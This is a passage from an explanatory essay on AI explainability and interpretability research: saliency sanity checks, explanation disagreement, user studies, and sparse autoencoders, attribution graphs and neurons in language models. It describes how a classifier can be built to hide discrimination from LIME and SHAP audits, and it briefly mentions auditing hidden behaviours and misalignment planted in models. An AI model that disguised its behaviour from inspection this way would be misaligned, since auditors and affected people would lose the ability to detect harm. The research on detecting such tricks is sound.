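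Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave practically the same map for the trained network and the scrambled one. So did Guided GradCAM, which builds on it. The maps changed for plain gradients and for GradCAM, which makes a coarser map from the gradients at a late layer.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After the researchers had randomized the weights in several blocks, the outline of the bird was still visible and the pixels with the largest attributions were mostly the same. But the signs of the attributions no longer matched the originals once the top layers were random. The outline survives because the method assigns zero attribution to any pixel that equals the baseline. If the image is a white digit on a black background and the baseline is black, only the digit's pixels can get a nonzero attribution,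 whatever the weights are. A viewer may take this as evidence that the network has learned to rely on the digit.

Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of training images and trained networks to memorise them. These networks gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a digit as evidence for its label. The researchers point out that an edge detector, which finds outlines in a picture without using any model, produces very similar images.

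The check can rule out a method, but it cannot show that a particular map is correct. A method that turned the weights into meaningless speckle would pass, because the speckle would change with the weights. Researchers still run the check on new methods and sometimes conclude too much from it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed a lot after scrambling, and says this suggests that they show what the model really sees.

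*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the result depends on the pictures. A picture of a single object leaves a method little else to highlight, even if the network is random. The researchers made images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. A correct map had to highlight the object its network was trained to name. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. This is good evidence that saliency maps can show which of two objects a label depends on, but few real questions about an output are that simple.

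### A classifier built to pass inspection

LIME and SHAP have a different weakness. They run the model on altered copies of a case, which often look unlike any real case. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed how a dishonest company could exploit this. They started with a classifier that decides purely by race or, for loans, by sex, then trained a second model to tell real records from altered copies. The discriminatory classifier handles records that look real, and a harmless rule handles those that look altered. A regulator who relies on LIME or SHAP therefore mostly sees the harmless rule.

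The researchers tried this on records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The table gives the share of test cases in which race or sex was no longer the top-ranked feature.

| Records | LIME, harmless rule with one feature | SHAP, one feature | SHAP, two features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 71% |
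| Loan applicants | 91% | 85% | Not tested |

In one defendant's case, LIME gave race a coefficient of −0.42 for the original classifier and zero for the disguised one. The classifier disguised to fool LIME made the same decision as the original for every real test record, but the version designed to fool SHAP matched the original in only 75% to 91% of cases.

An explanation that shows no bias is therefore poor evidence that a model is unbiased when the model's owner has a reason to deceive. The experiment is much weaker evidence about ordinary models, because ordinary training does not build in a detector for altered copies of an input. The trick also works only on a regulator who looks at nothing but explanations. Anyone who compared the decisions for black and white defendants would have noticed the discrimination, because the classifier labelled every black defendant high-risk. *SHLIME*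 (2025) tries to make LIME and SHAP resist this attack.

### Two explanations of the same output

Explanations can conflict even when nobody cheats. For the refused loan applicant, income ranks last of the three inputs by gradient but first by integrated gradients with a baseline of zero.

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreements between their explanations. One remembered a loan denial where bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

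The researchers then measured disagreement among six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. One of their measures, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Another, rank agreement, counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. If one method's top three are debt, income and age, and another's are income, debt and savings, the feature agreement is 2/3 and the rank agreement is 0.

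For a network that sorts news articles by topic, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of explanation methods. For a network that predicts defendants' risk scores from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs had a negative rank correlation for some defendants, so one method tended to reverse the other's order. For photographs, the results depended on whether the methods scored patches or single pixels. LIME and SHAP, which scored patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture, scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

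Two explanations can disagree and both be faithful. Both explanations of the loan refusal are correct, because one concerns small changes and the other a comparison with the baseline. Krishna and colleagues found a similar pattern. Plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with a simpler method that multiplies the gradient by the input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Methods also disagreed about logistic regression, whose formula anyone can read, so the opacity of the model cannot be the only cause of disagreement.

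A practitioner still has to decide which explanation to use. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half of them from industry, pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. When SHAP was one of the two, they chose it 66.7% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Relying on intuition is worrying because people most need an explanation when a model has done something they did not expect.

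The researchers highlight that 86% of responses about everyday work described either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no way of settling disagreements. Only 14 people answered that question. Seven had personal rules, five had no method and two proposed measuring faithfulness.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that explanation methods agree, with a setting for how much agreement to aim for. It treats explanations as one of several signals for finding faults in a model. The other signals are still needed because two methods that agree can both be wrong.

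### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to emotion. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number, so some came out positive by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. It lists attribution methods and several ways of inspecting networks' internals, including sparse autoencoders, that can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

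The researchers' own experiments used probes. A probe is a simple model trained to predict a fact from a network's activations, such as whether a film review is positive. If the probe succeeds, people often conclude that the network has learned to represent that fact. On 1,000 sentences from film reviews, probes did far better than guessing at every layer of BERT, an older language model. The researchers then gave BERT random weights 100 times and trained probes on each random version. Probes on the trained model did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on the random versions. Even a random network turns "wonderful" and "awful" into different numbers, and a probe can learn which is which.

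Their test for whether a result means anything is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks).

If the trained network beats all 100 random ones, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If 20 of them match or beat it, p is 21/101, or about 0.21, which is weak evidence that training made a difference.

Some findings held up in comparisons with random versions of the models. The middle layers of BERT held more information about parts of speech than the random versions did, although this advantage was much smaller than their advantage over guessing. The last layers of another language model, Pythia, held more information about the locations of places than random layers did. These comparisons separate what training added from what was already present in the words.

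The paper proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty. A researcher would specify which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what form it may take, and how to measure its errors. The best explanation e is the one with the lowest average error,

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

where D measures how far apart two answers are.

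Several explanations may fit a network's behavior equally well. Suppose a network copies a yes-or-no input to two neurons, A and B, and outputs yes if either is on. Switching B off never changes the output, so "the network works through A" fits perfectly, and so does "the network works through B". A researcher who checks only what the network outputs for each input can't distinguish the two explanations and should report both. Distinguishing them takes more tests. When the input is no, forcing A on makes the output yes, which contradicts the explanation that mentions only B. Forcing B on rules out the one that mentions only A, so the remaining explanation is that the network uses both. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish the candidate explanations.

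Some researchers think that better methods will fix these failures without a new statistical framework. The paper answers that many of the fixes so far, such as comparisons with random baselines, were already statistical. That seems right, but the paper is a position statement and doesn't test whether researchers who follow its advice produce better explanations. It also calls ruling out random networks "a low bar", and it excludes studies of what people understand, which need separate experiments.

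### Visible weights and the price of an apartment

A perfectly faithful explanation can still fail to help anyone. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this with linear formulas, whose weights explain their predictions completely. Across four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated apartment prices with a formula's help. Some saw the formula's weights and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two facts about the apartment or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the two formulas made the same prediction for nearly all of them.

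In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact formula as a black box. On ordinary apartments, following the model more closely would have improved their estimates.

Seeing the weights also made people worse at catching a serious mistake. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, gave the same result.

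In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth, with 800 people, except among those who saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual number of bathrooms. The researchers think the weights overloaded people with information, so they didn't notice that the apartment was unusual.

In the first experiment, people rated their confidence in the visible two-fact formula 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale than their confidence in the eight-fact black box, but they did not follow the formula more closely. In the second experiment, confidence did not differ either.

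Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues still see good reasons to use readable models, and their own work provides one. They designed the misleading apartment by reading the formula and noticing how much bathrooms added to the predicted price. The same weights that distracted people pricing one apartment helped the researchers predict where the model would fail. This supports engineers using explanations for debugging, although none of the experiments tested engineers.

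Readable models also have to be small. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019), 1,000 people worked through simple models by hand, and their accuracy fell as the number of operations rose.

### Clinicians and a biased diagnostic model

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), a trial that Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues published in the medical journal JAMA, tested whether explanations help professionals notice a bad model. The participants worked at hospitals in 13 American states. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that there were 572 of them and that each saw descriptions of nine hospital patients, along with six diagnostic predictions from the AI. The researchers deliberately biased some of the models and chose at random which participants would also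 see explanations, which were images marking what the model had relied on.

Diagnostic accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher with an ordinary model and its explanations than without AI. That figure combines the effects of the prediction and the explanation, so it does not show how much the explanation added. A biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not significantly reduce that loss.

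According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant evidence, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians could have recognized that a prediction was unreliable by noticing that the highlighted area had nothing to do with the diagnosis. In this respect the explanations were faithful enough to expose the bias, but the clinicians still made worse diagnoses. They were judging written cases in a survey and might have behaved differently with real patients.

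### Whether explanations improve decisions

Later reviews mostly confirm that explanations add little on average. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026) combined studies with 4,589 participants. People did better with AI and explanations than with no help, but only slightly better than with AI alone, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. An earlier analysis, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2025), also concluded that explanations were not the main cause of the improvement.

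By contrast, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new experiments appear, found in October 2026 that people gained more from AI when it gave an explanation (p = 0.002). But this result compares different experiments, and those with explanations may also have used different tasks or participants. A study that randomly gives some people an explanation and others only the prediction is better evidence.

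Medical studies disagree on whether explanations improve performance. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that tested this, of which five showed an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes one of the more reliable experiments, in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also had a saliency map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant.

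Laypeople may gain more from explanations. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and colleagues, 2025), 4,302 online participants classified radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and explanations improved their performance.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a reason for such differences. It reanalyzed two earlier experiments, one on detecting deceptive text and one on judging whether a text is positive or negative. All three kinds of explanation improved people's decisions about deception, but they hardly helped with positive and negative texts because they contained little that people had not already used. The paper suggests first testing people without explanations and then choosing explanations that supply what they missed. By this measure, a highlighted word is useful if it draws someone's attention to evidence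 they overlooked, even if it reveals little about how the model reached its output.

### Trust without better decisions

Higher trust is a good result only if the model is reliable. In the medical studies, explanations raised clinicians' trust or similar attitudes in four cases, lowered them in three and had no effect in three. Some of the decreases were desirable because the explanations accompanied incorrect advice from the AI.

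People may also judge a model by how sensible its explanations look. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) describes an image classification experiment in which implausible explanations, compared with plausible ones, made people underestimate the system's accuracy. It also describes an experiment showing that people can prefer and trust a decision aid that makes their performance worse. Asking users whether they like an explanation therefore cannot replace testing their decisions, and neither can replace testing the explanation's faithfulness.

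This matters more now that language models can write fluent explanations for any prediction. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only an AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI. The share was about the same among people who also read neutral explanations, and lower among those who read explanations written to persuade them.

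## What researchers find inside language models

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers study a network's weights and activations to try to work out the computation inside it. Most of this research now concerns language models. If researchers knew what each part of a model did, they might be able to explain an answer by listing the parts that produced it.

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer gives each token a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and updates it layer by layer. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which contains the neurons. Both blocks add their results to the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into a probability for every possible next token. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, the stream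 has 4,096 numbers per token, and each of the 32 layers has 14,336 neurons, for a total of about 459,000.

### Three concepts in two neurons

Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but others, which researchers call polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image network, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such neurons make it hard to read a model neuron by neuron, because an engineer who sees one of them active cannot tell from its activation alone what the network has detected.

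The best-known explanation is superposition, in which concepts share neurons and each concept has its own combination of them. For example, two neurons might have to store three concepts: cooking, chess and rain. On a graph with the first neuron's activation on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical axis, each concept is an arrow of length 1, and the arrows point 120 degrees apart. This arrangement requires negative activations, which neurons in many current language models can produce.

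To read a concept back, a later layer takes the dot product of the stored numbers with that concept's vector and sets any negative result to zero.

| Concepts in the text | Stored numbers | Cooking reads | Chess reads | Rain reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chess | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rain | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooking and chess | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
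| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works perfectly when a text contains only one of the concepts. With two, both readings drop to half, and with all three, the readings are the same as for a text that contains none. But if each concept appears independently in 1% of texts, 99% of the texts that contain any of them contain exactly one. Training lowers the average error, so it can produce an arrangement that fails only in rare cases. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic showed that small artificial networks learn such arrangements.

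The first neuron is at −0.5 for both chess and rain, so its activation means little without the second neuron's. If real models work this way, researchers have to find the arrows before they can interpret the activations.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model to find those arrows. It has many more internal features than the model has numbers at that point. For a list of activations x, it computes a strength for each feature,

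fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ),

and rebuilds the list by adding up the features' arrows dᵢ, each of length 1, in proportion to their strengths:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

Training adjusts the e's, b's and d's to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets its size. The example with three concepts needs this penalty because the three arrows add up to zero, so strengths of 1, 0 and 0 rebuild the cooking text exactly, but so do 2, 1 and 1. The penalty favours the first set because its strengths add up to 1 instead of 4.

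The penalty also causes errors. If λ is 0.2, a strength of 0.9 for cooking gives a total of 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19, slightly lower than the 0.20 for the correct strength of 1, so the autoencoder understates the concept. A text about cooking and chess can be represented by two features at strength 1, or by one feature at strength 1 whose arrow points to (0.5, 0.87). The single feature incurs half the penalty. An autoencoder with spare features may therefore learn "cooking and chess" as one concept, even if the model never uses the combination as a single concept.

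People or language models then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most. For some features, changing the value changes the model's output in the way the label suggests. In 2024 Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models, and when researchers fixed it at a high value, the model identified itself as the bridge.

The explanation leaves out any part of x that the autoencoder fails to rebuild, and this part can be large. When OpenAI researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features, the model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Chris Olah, one of the field's founders, wrote in a 2024 Anthropic update that a year earlier he would have named superposition as the field's most important problem. By the time of the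 update, autoencoders could extract readable features from large models, but probably only a small fraction of those present.

Readable features can also come from an untrained model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. Automated labels fitted the features about as well as they fitted features from trained models. As with the probes on random versions of BERT, the features may reflect differences already present in the words. A clearly labeled feature is therefore weak evidence of what the model learned in training, unless changing the feature also changes the output as the label suggests.

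Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Neel Nanda leads, tried autoencoders on the practical task of detecting harmful requests. A simple probe trained directly on the activations did better, especially on requests unlike those in its training data. By December 2025, Smith and colleagues on the same team were arguing that researchers should pick problems that matter for safety and measure progress by their empirical results on those problems.

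### Tracing an answer about Dallas

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers used a method related to the sparse autoencoder to trace how a model produces individual answers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic was then selling. In one example, the model completes a sentence giving the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answers "Austin".

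The researchers first built a replacement model by swapping the neurons in the MLP blocks for 30 million features trained to reproduce what those blocks do. They left the attention blocks unchanged. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and adds its own arrow to the outputs of the MLP blocks at that layer and later layers.

The replacement is imperfect, so the researchers corrected it for each prompt. They ran the original model on the Dallas sentence and recorded which words its attention blocks drew information from, along with the difference between the features' results and the real ones at every step. They then held the attention fixed in the replacement and added the differences back in as "error nodes". With these corrections, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

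With the attention fixed, each feature's effect on a later feature is its activation times the weight of the connection between them. An attribution graph shows these effects as arrows from the words of the prompt, through the features, to the answer. In an example with invented numbers, the features that promote the word "Austin" might receive 4 from features for Texas, 3 from features that promote naming a capital, 1 directly from features for Dallas and 2 from error nodes. The total is 10, of which the 2 from error nodes is unexplained. A full graph is far too large to read, so a program removes the weakest arrows, and researchers group similar features by hand.

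The graph for the Dallas sentence shows two steps. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which then combine with features that promote naming a capital to raise the probability of "Austin". The graph also shows a weaker direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model was partly using an association between the two cities.

To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and put the activations of California features in their place. The model then answered "Sacramento". When they used Georgia features instead, it answered "Atlanta".

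This comes much closer to a reason than a list of highlighted words would. A teacher who asked a pupil why they had said "Austin" would probably accept "because Dallas is in Texas". The word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so attributing the answer to words in the prompt could not have revealed the middle step. The swap also shows that the step affected this particular answer.

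The researchers reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they mostly chose their published examples from the successes. Even a successful graph covers only a small part of what the model did. The error nodes, which represent the corrections, have no labels. In tests on a smaller model, a replacement without the corrections picked the same next word as the original only about half the time, so the replacement relies heavily on them to match the original.

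Because the attention is held fixed, the graph also doesn't show why the model's attention blocks fetched information from the word "Dallas", only what the model did with that word. This matters little when a sentence contains only one city. But if someone asks the model to choose among four options, the choice may depend mostly on which option the attention blocks fetch information from, and then the graph doesn't show why the model chose it. Reading a graph is also slow. A researcher needed a few hours to understand one for a prompt of a few dozen words.

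### Cammarata's case against superposition

Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs both replace a model's neurons with features that a second model has learned. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that the neurons themselves are readable, though he calls the essay a working hypothesis. If he is right, researchers could avoid the replacement step and its errors. Cammarata helped discover the standard examples of superposition in image networks and now works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools.

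Part of Cammarata's argument concerns those old examples. In 2019 he and Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons for later neurons to read back, as the later layer reads back cooking in the two-neuron example. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. It was also the only such circuit they published, and he knows of no other.

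He also retrained InceptionV1 with newer design features that help deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in the new version, which had the same size and training data. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. According to the superposition hypothesis, neurons in the smaller versions should have each responded to unrelated things. Instead, they covered broader concepts. For example, a smaller version had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific kinds. The comparison with the original is the strongest evidence in the essay because he changed the design and kept the size and data the same, though it is evidence about image networks.

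For language models, Cammarata relies on audits, which he calls preliminary. In 2023 a human rater at Anthropic gave the median neuron of a small language model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. His new estimates are for Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and count "neuron poles". A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron whose activation can be positive or negative has two. Roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with smaller related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and he and his colleagues do not yet understand the other 2% to 4%.

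The figure of 90% depends on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to sea voyages and to steam engines of the period. Counting only the strong response gives it one job, while including the weak ones might give it three. Cammarata says the figure depends on such thresholds and that people should treat it as a rough guide. He included it because early readers felt lost without a number.

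He thinks that most of the remaining mixtures come from neurons that first detect one pattern and then extend to related ones, a process he calls recursive generalization. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its inputs were unrelated. Poor tools can also make a neuron seem to respond to unrelated things. One tool reported unrelated functions for the Titanic neuron because it analyzed only the preceding text, and so missed that the neuron often detected that the word "boat" was about to come.

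Even if the 90% figure is right, it applies to a model's parts, not to its answers. In the loan network, all three inputs had plain names and the arithmetic was complete, but it was still hard to say why the applicant was refused. Good names for neurons would give researchers a similar starting point for a language model.

### Tests of sparsity and description

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more of the measurements. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, whose neurons are divided into groups called experts. For each token, a small part of the network called the router chooses a few experts to use.

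Researchers described three ways neurons could have turned out to be unreadable. The meaningful units might be groups of neurons instead of single ones, a neuron might respond strongly to more things than a short description can cover, or descriptions might be too vague to predict when a neuron fires.

To see how many neurons matter at once, researchers switched off the 92.2% of expert neurons with the weakest activations on each token. The model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. The model therefore hardly uses most of the weak activations that make a neuron seem to respond to a jumble of unrelated things.

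The researchers then traced which earlier parts of the model drive each neuron and which later parts use its output. They grouped each neuron's activations by these roles, or "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron responds to Colorado and also has a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

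For the last test, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Another model then used each description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the comparison passages were random text. This test is fairly easy because random text is rarely related to a neuron's subject. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the model is wrong on 5% of the passages where it fires and 5% of those where it doesn't. In 100,000 passages, the model would correctly identify 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires, but would also flag 4,995 where it doesn't, so only about 2% of the flagged passages would be correct.

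In one harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, and then put back activations that a model had simulated from the description alone. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, this repaired 73% of the damage that the best possible simulation could have repaired. In another harder test, a model used the descriptions to write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These results are good evidence that the descriptions capture what makes the neurons fire.

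In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the results are based on, and points out that people want interpretability mainly for surprising behaviour. The post calls for tests on nonsense, prompts designed to break a model's rules, patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, and odd tokens that make models malfunction. It also proposes that an explanation should tell people more than they would learn by reading the prompt. The Dallas graph partly meets this standard, because it separates the route through Texas from the direct association. A "Colorado" label on a neuron that fires on a question about Denver adds very little to what the prompt already shows.

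### What a neuron adds to the output

Most research on neurons covers what makes them fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, also covers what they do when they fire. Each neuron has one fixed list of numbers, called its output vector. When the neuron fires, it multiplies this vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. A negative activation reverses the vector's signs.

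Shone and Dunlap translate these vectors into words with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of gradients, which here measure how much each number near the end of the model changes when each number at an earlier layer changes. The J-lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts. Multiplying a vector by the average table shows which words that vector tends to make more likely later on.

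One neuron in a version of Llama-3.1-8B pushes the model toward the word "John" in response to two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic, or responsive to several unrelated concepts, when judged only by the inputs that make it fire. An automated description based on those inputs does not include the name.

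Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This differs from Cammarata's claim, because a neuron that added chess to one token and rain to another would still count as adding one concept at a time. Shone and Dunlap's measure is more relevant to explaining a single answer, because only what the neuron did on that occasion matters.

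They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers to test whether a vector's meaning changes from layer to layer, and found that it stays roughly the same across most of them. Making a model get a fact wrong, however, usually required changing many neurons. Most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could interpret them, but no single neuron held the fact itself. An explanation of the answer "Austin" would therefore have to mention a group of neurons that each made that answer slightly more likely, and removing any one of them would probably not change the answer.

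The neurons also have practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had added to a model.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two camps. She thinks models close to full capacity store overlapping concepts in the residual stream but not in their neurons. One of her reasons is that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, as when cooking and chess both dropped to half strength. Another is that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. This is plausible for Llama-3.1-8B, where about 459,000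 neurons share a stream of only 4,096 numbers. If she is right, the picture of three concepts in two numbers applies to the stream, and Cammarata could also be right about the neurons.

### How many neurons one token needs

The sparsity figures from Tigges and colleagues all come from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group that posts as inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. They measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%.

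Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed was about 20 times higher. The same happened in every family of dense models (those without experts).

| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
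| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

If each of those 286,000 neurons had a perfect 15-word description, the descriptions for one token would total about 4.3 million words. An answer of a few paragraphs has hundreds of tokens.

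The group also questions the figure for Goodfire's model. Tigges and colleagues did not alter one expert that the model uses for every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert, the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule rose from about 8% to about 18%, although ranking all the neurons together lowered the share needed to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router sends them similar tokens. The neurons looked almost as selective when the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead. The group has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

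These counts show that understanding individual neurons is not enough to explain an answer. They do not refute Cammarata's claim about what neurons mean, because a neuron can have one clear function even if 286,000 others are active at the same time. As for his 90% figure, inneratom-ai say they will test it in a separate study.

The counts may also exaggerate the difficulty, because keeping the loss low means preserving everything the model does with a token, including grammar, style and predictions about later text. A question about one answer usually concerns much less. As inneratom-ai acknowledge, the research lab Transluce had shown in November 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be small and still faithful. About 100 neurons are enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. For questions like the one about Dallas, researchers have found small sets of neurons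 that carry out the step from the city to the state, and changing them changes the answer. Explaining why the model answered Austin and not Sacramento requires only the neurons that separate those two answers. Nobody has shown how small such a set can be for an answer that takes several pages of reasoning.

### Descriptions of activations in plain language

After these results, Anthropic's interpretability team pursued other approaches instead of returning to full decomposition. The priorities that Lindsey published in December 2026 include monitoring models by inspecting their activations directly and describing what models do at several levels of detail. Some of the team's newer methods translate activations into words without analyzing individual neurons or features.

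The J-lens, applied to the residual stream in the middle of a computation, produces a short, changing list of words for the concepts the model is working with, including words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these concepts to the small part of a person's brain activity that the person can describe and use deliberately. If the comparison holds, the lens misses the model's automatic processing, which an answer could depend on.

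The lens is also sensitive to noise. If nine positions in a text give a gradient of 1 and a tenth gives −19, the average is −1, so one bad position reverses the sign. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate table for each and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. It found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. They ask readers to treat the result like a colleague's preliminary experiment.

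Other methods produce whole sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an autoencoder that uses ordinary text instead of a list of feature strengths. One part of the system writes a description of an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, so researchers don't need examples of correct descriptions to train it. Researchers at Anthropic have also trained language models to answer questions about their own activations, and tested them on tasks unlike those they were trained on, such as uncovering misalignment that further training had introduced.

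A sentence describing a model's activation is much easier to use than a list of 286,000 neurons, but harder to check. The description can contain enough information to reconstruct the activation and still include a false detail, if that detail doesn't affect the reconstruction. A true description may also name something the model represented but did not use. If a description indicates that the model represented Texas, researchers still have to replace Texas with California in the model's activations and see whether the answer changes.

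## What models say about their own reasons

If asked, a chatbot that has advised a bank to refuse a loan will explain its advice, usually in clear prose. The explanation is another output of the same network. The model generates it one token at a time, as a likely continuation of the conversation so far, including its own answer. Its training text contained many explanations written by people, so it can produce a plausible one for almost any answer.

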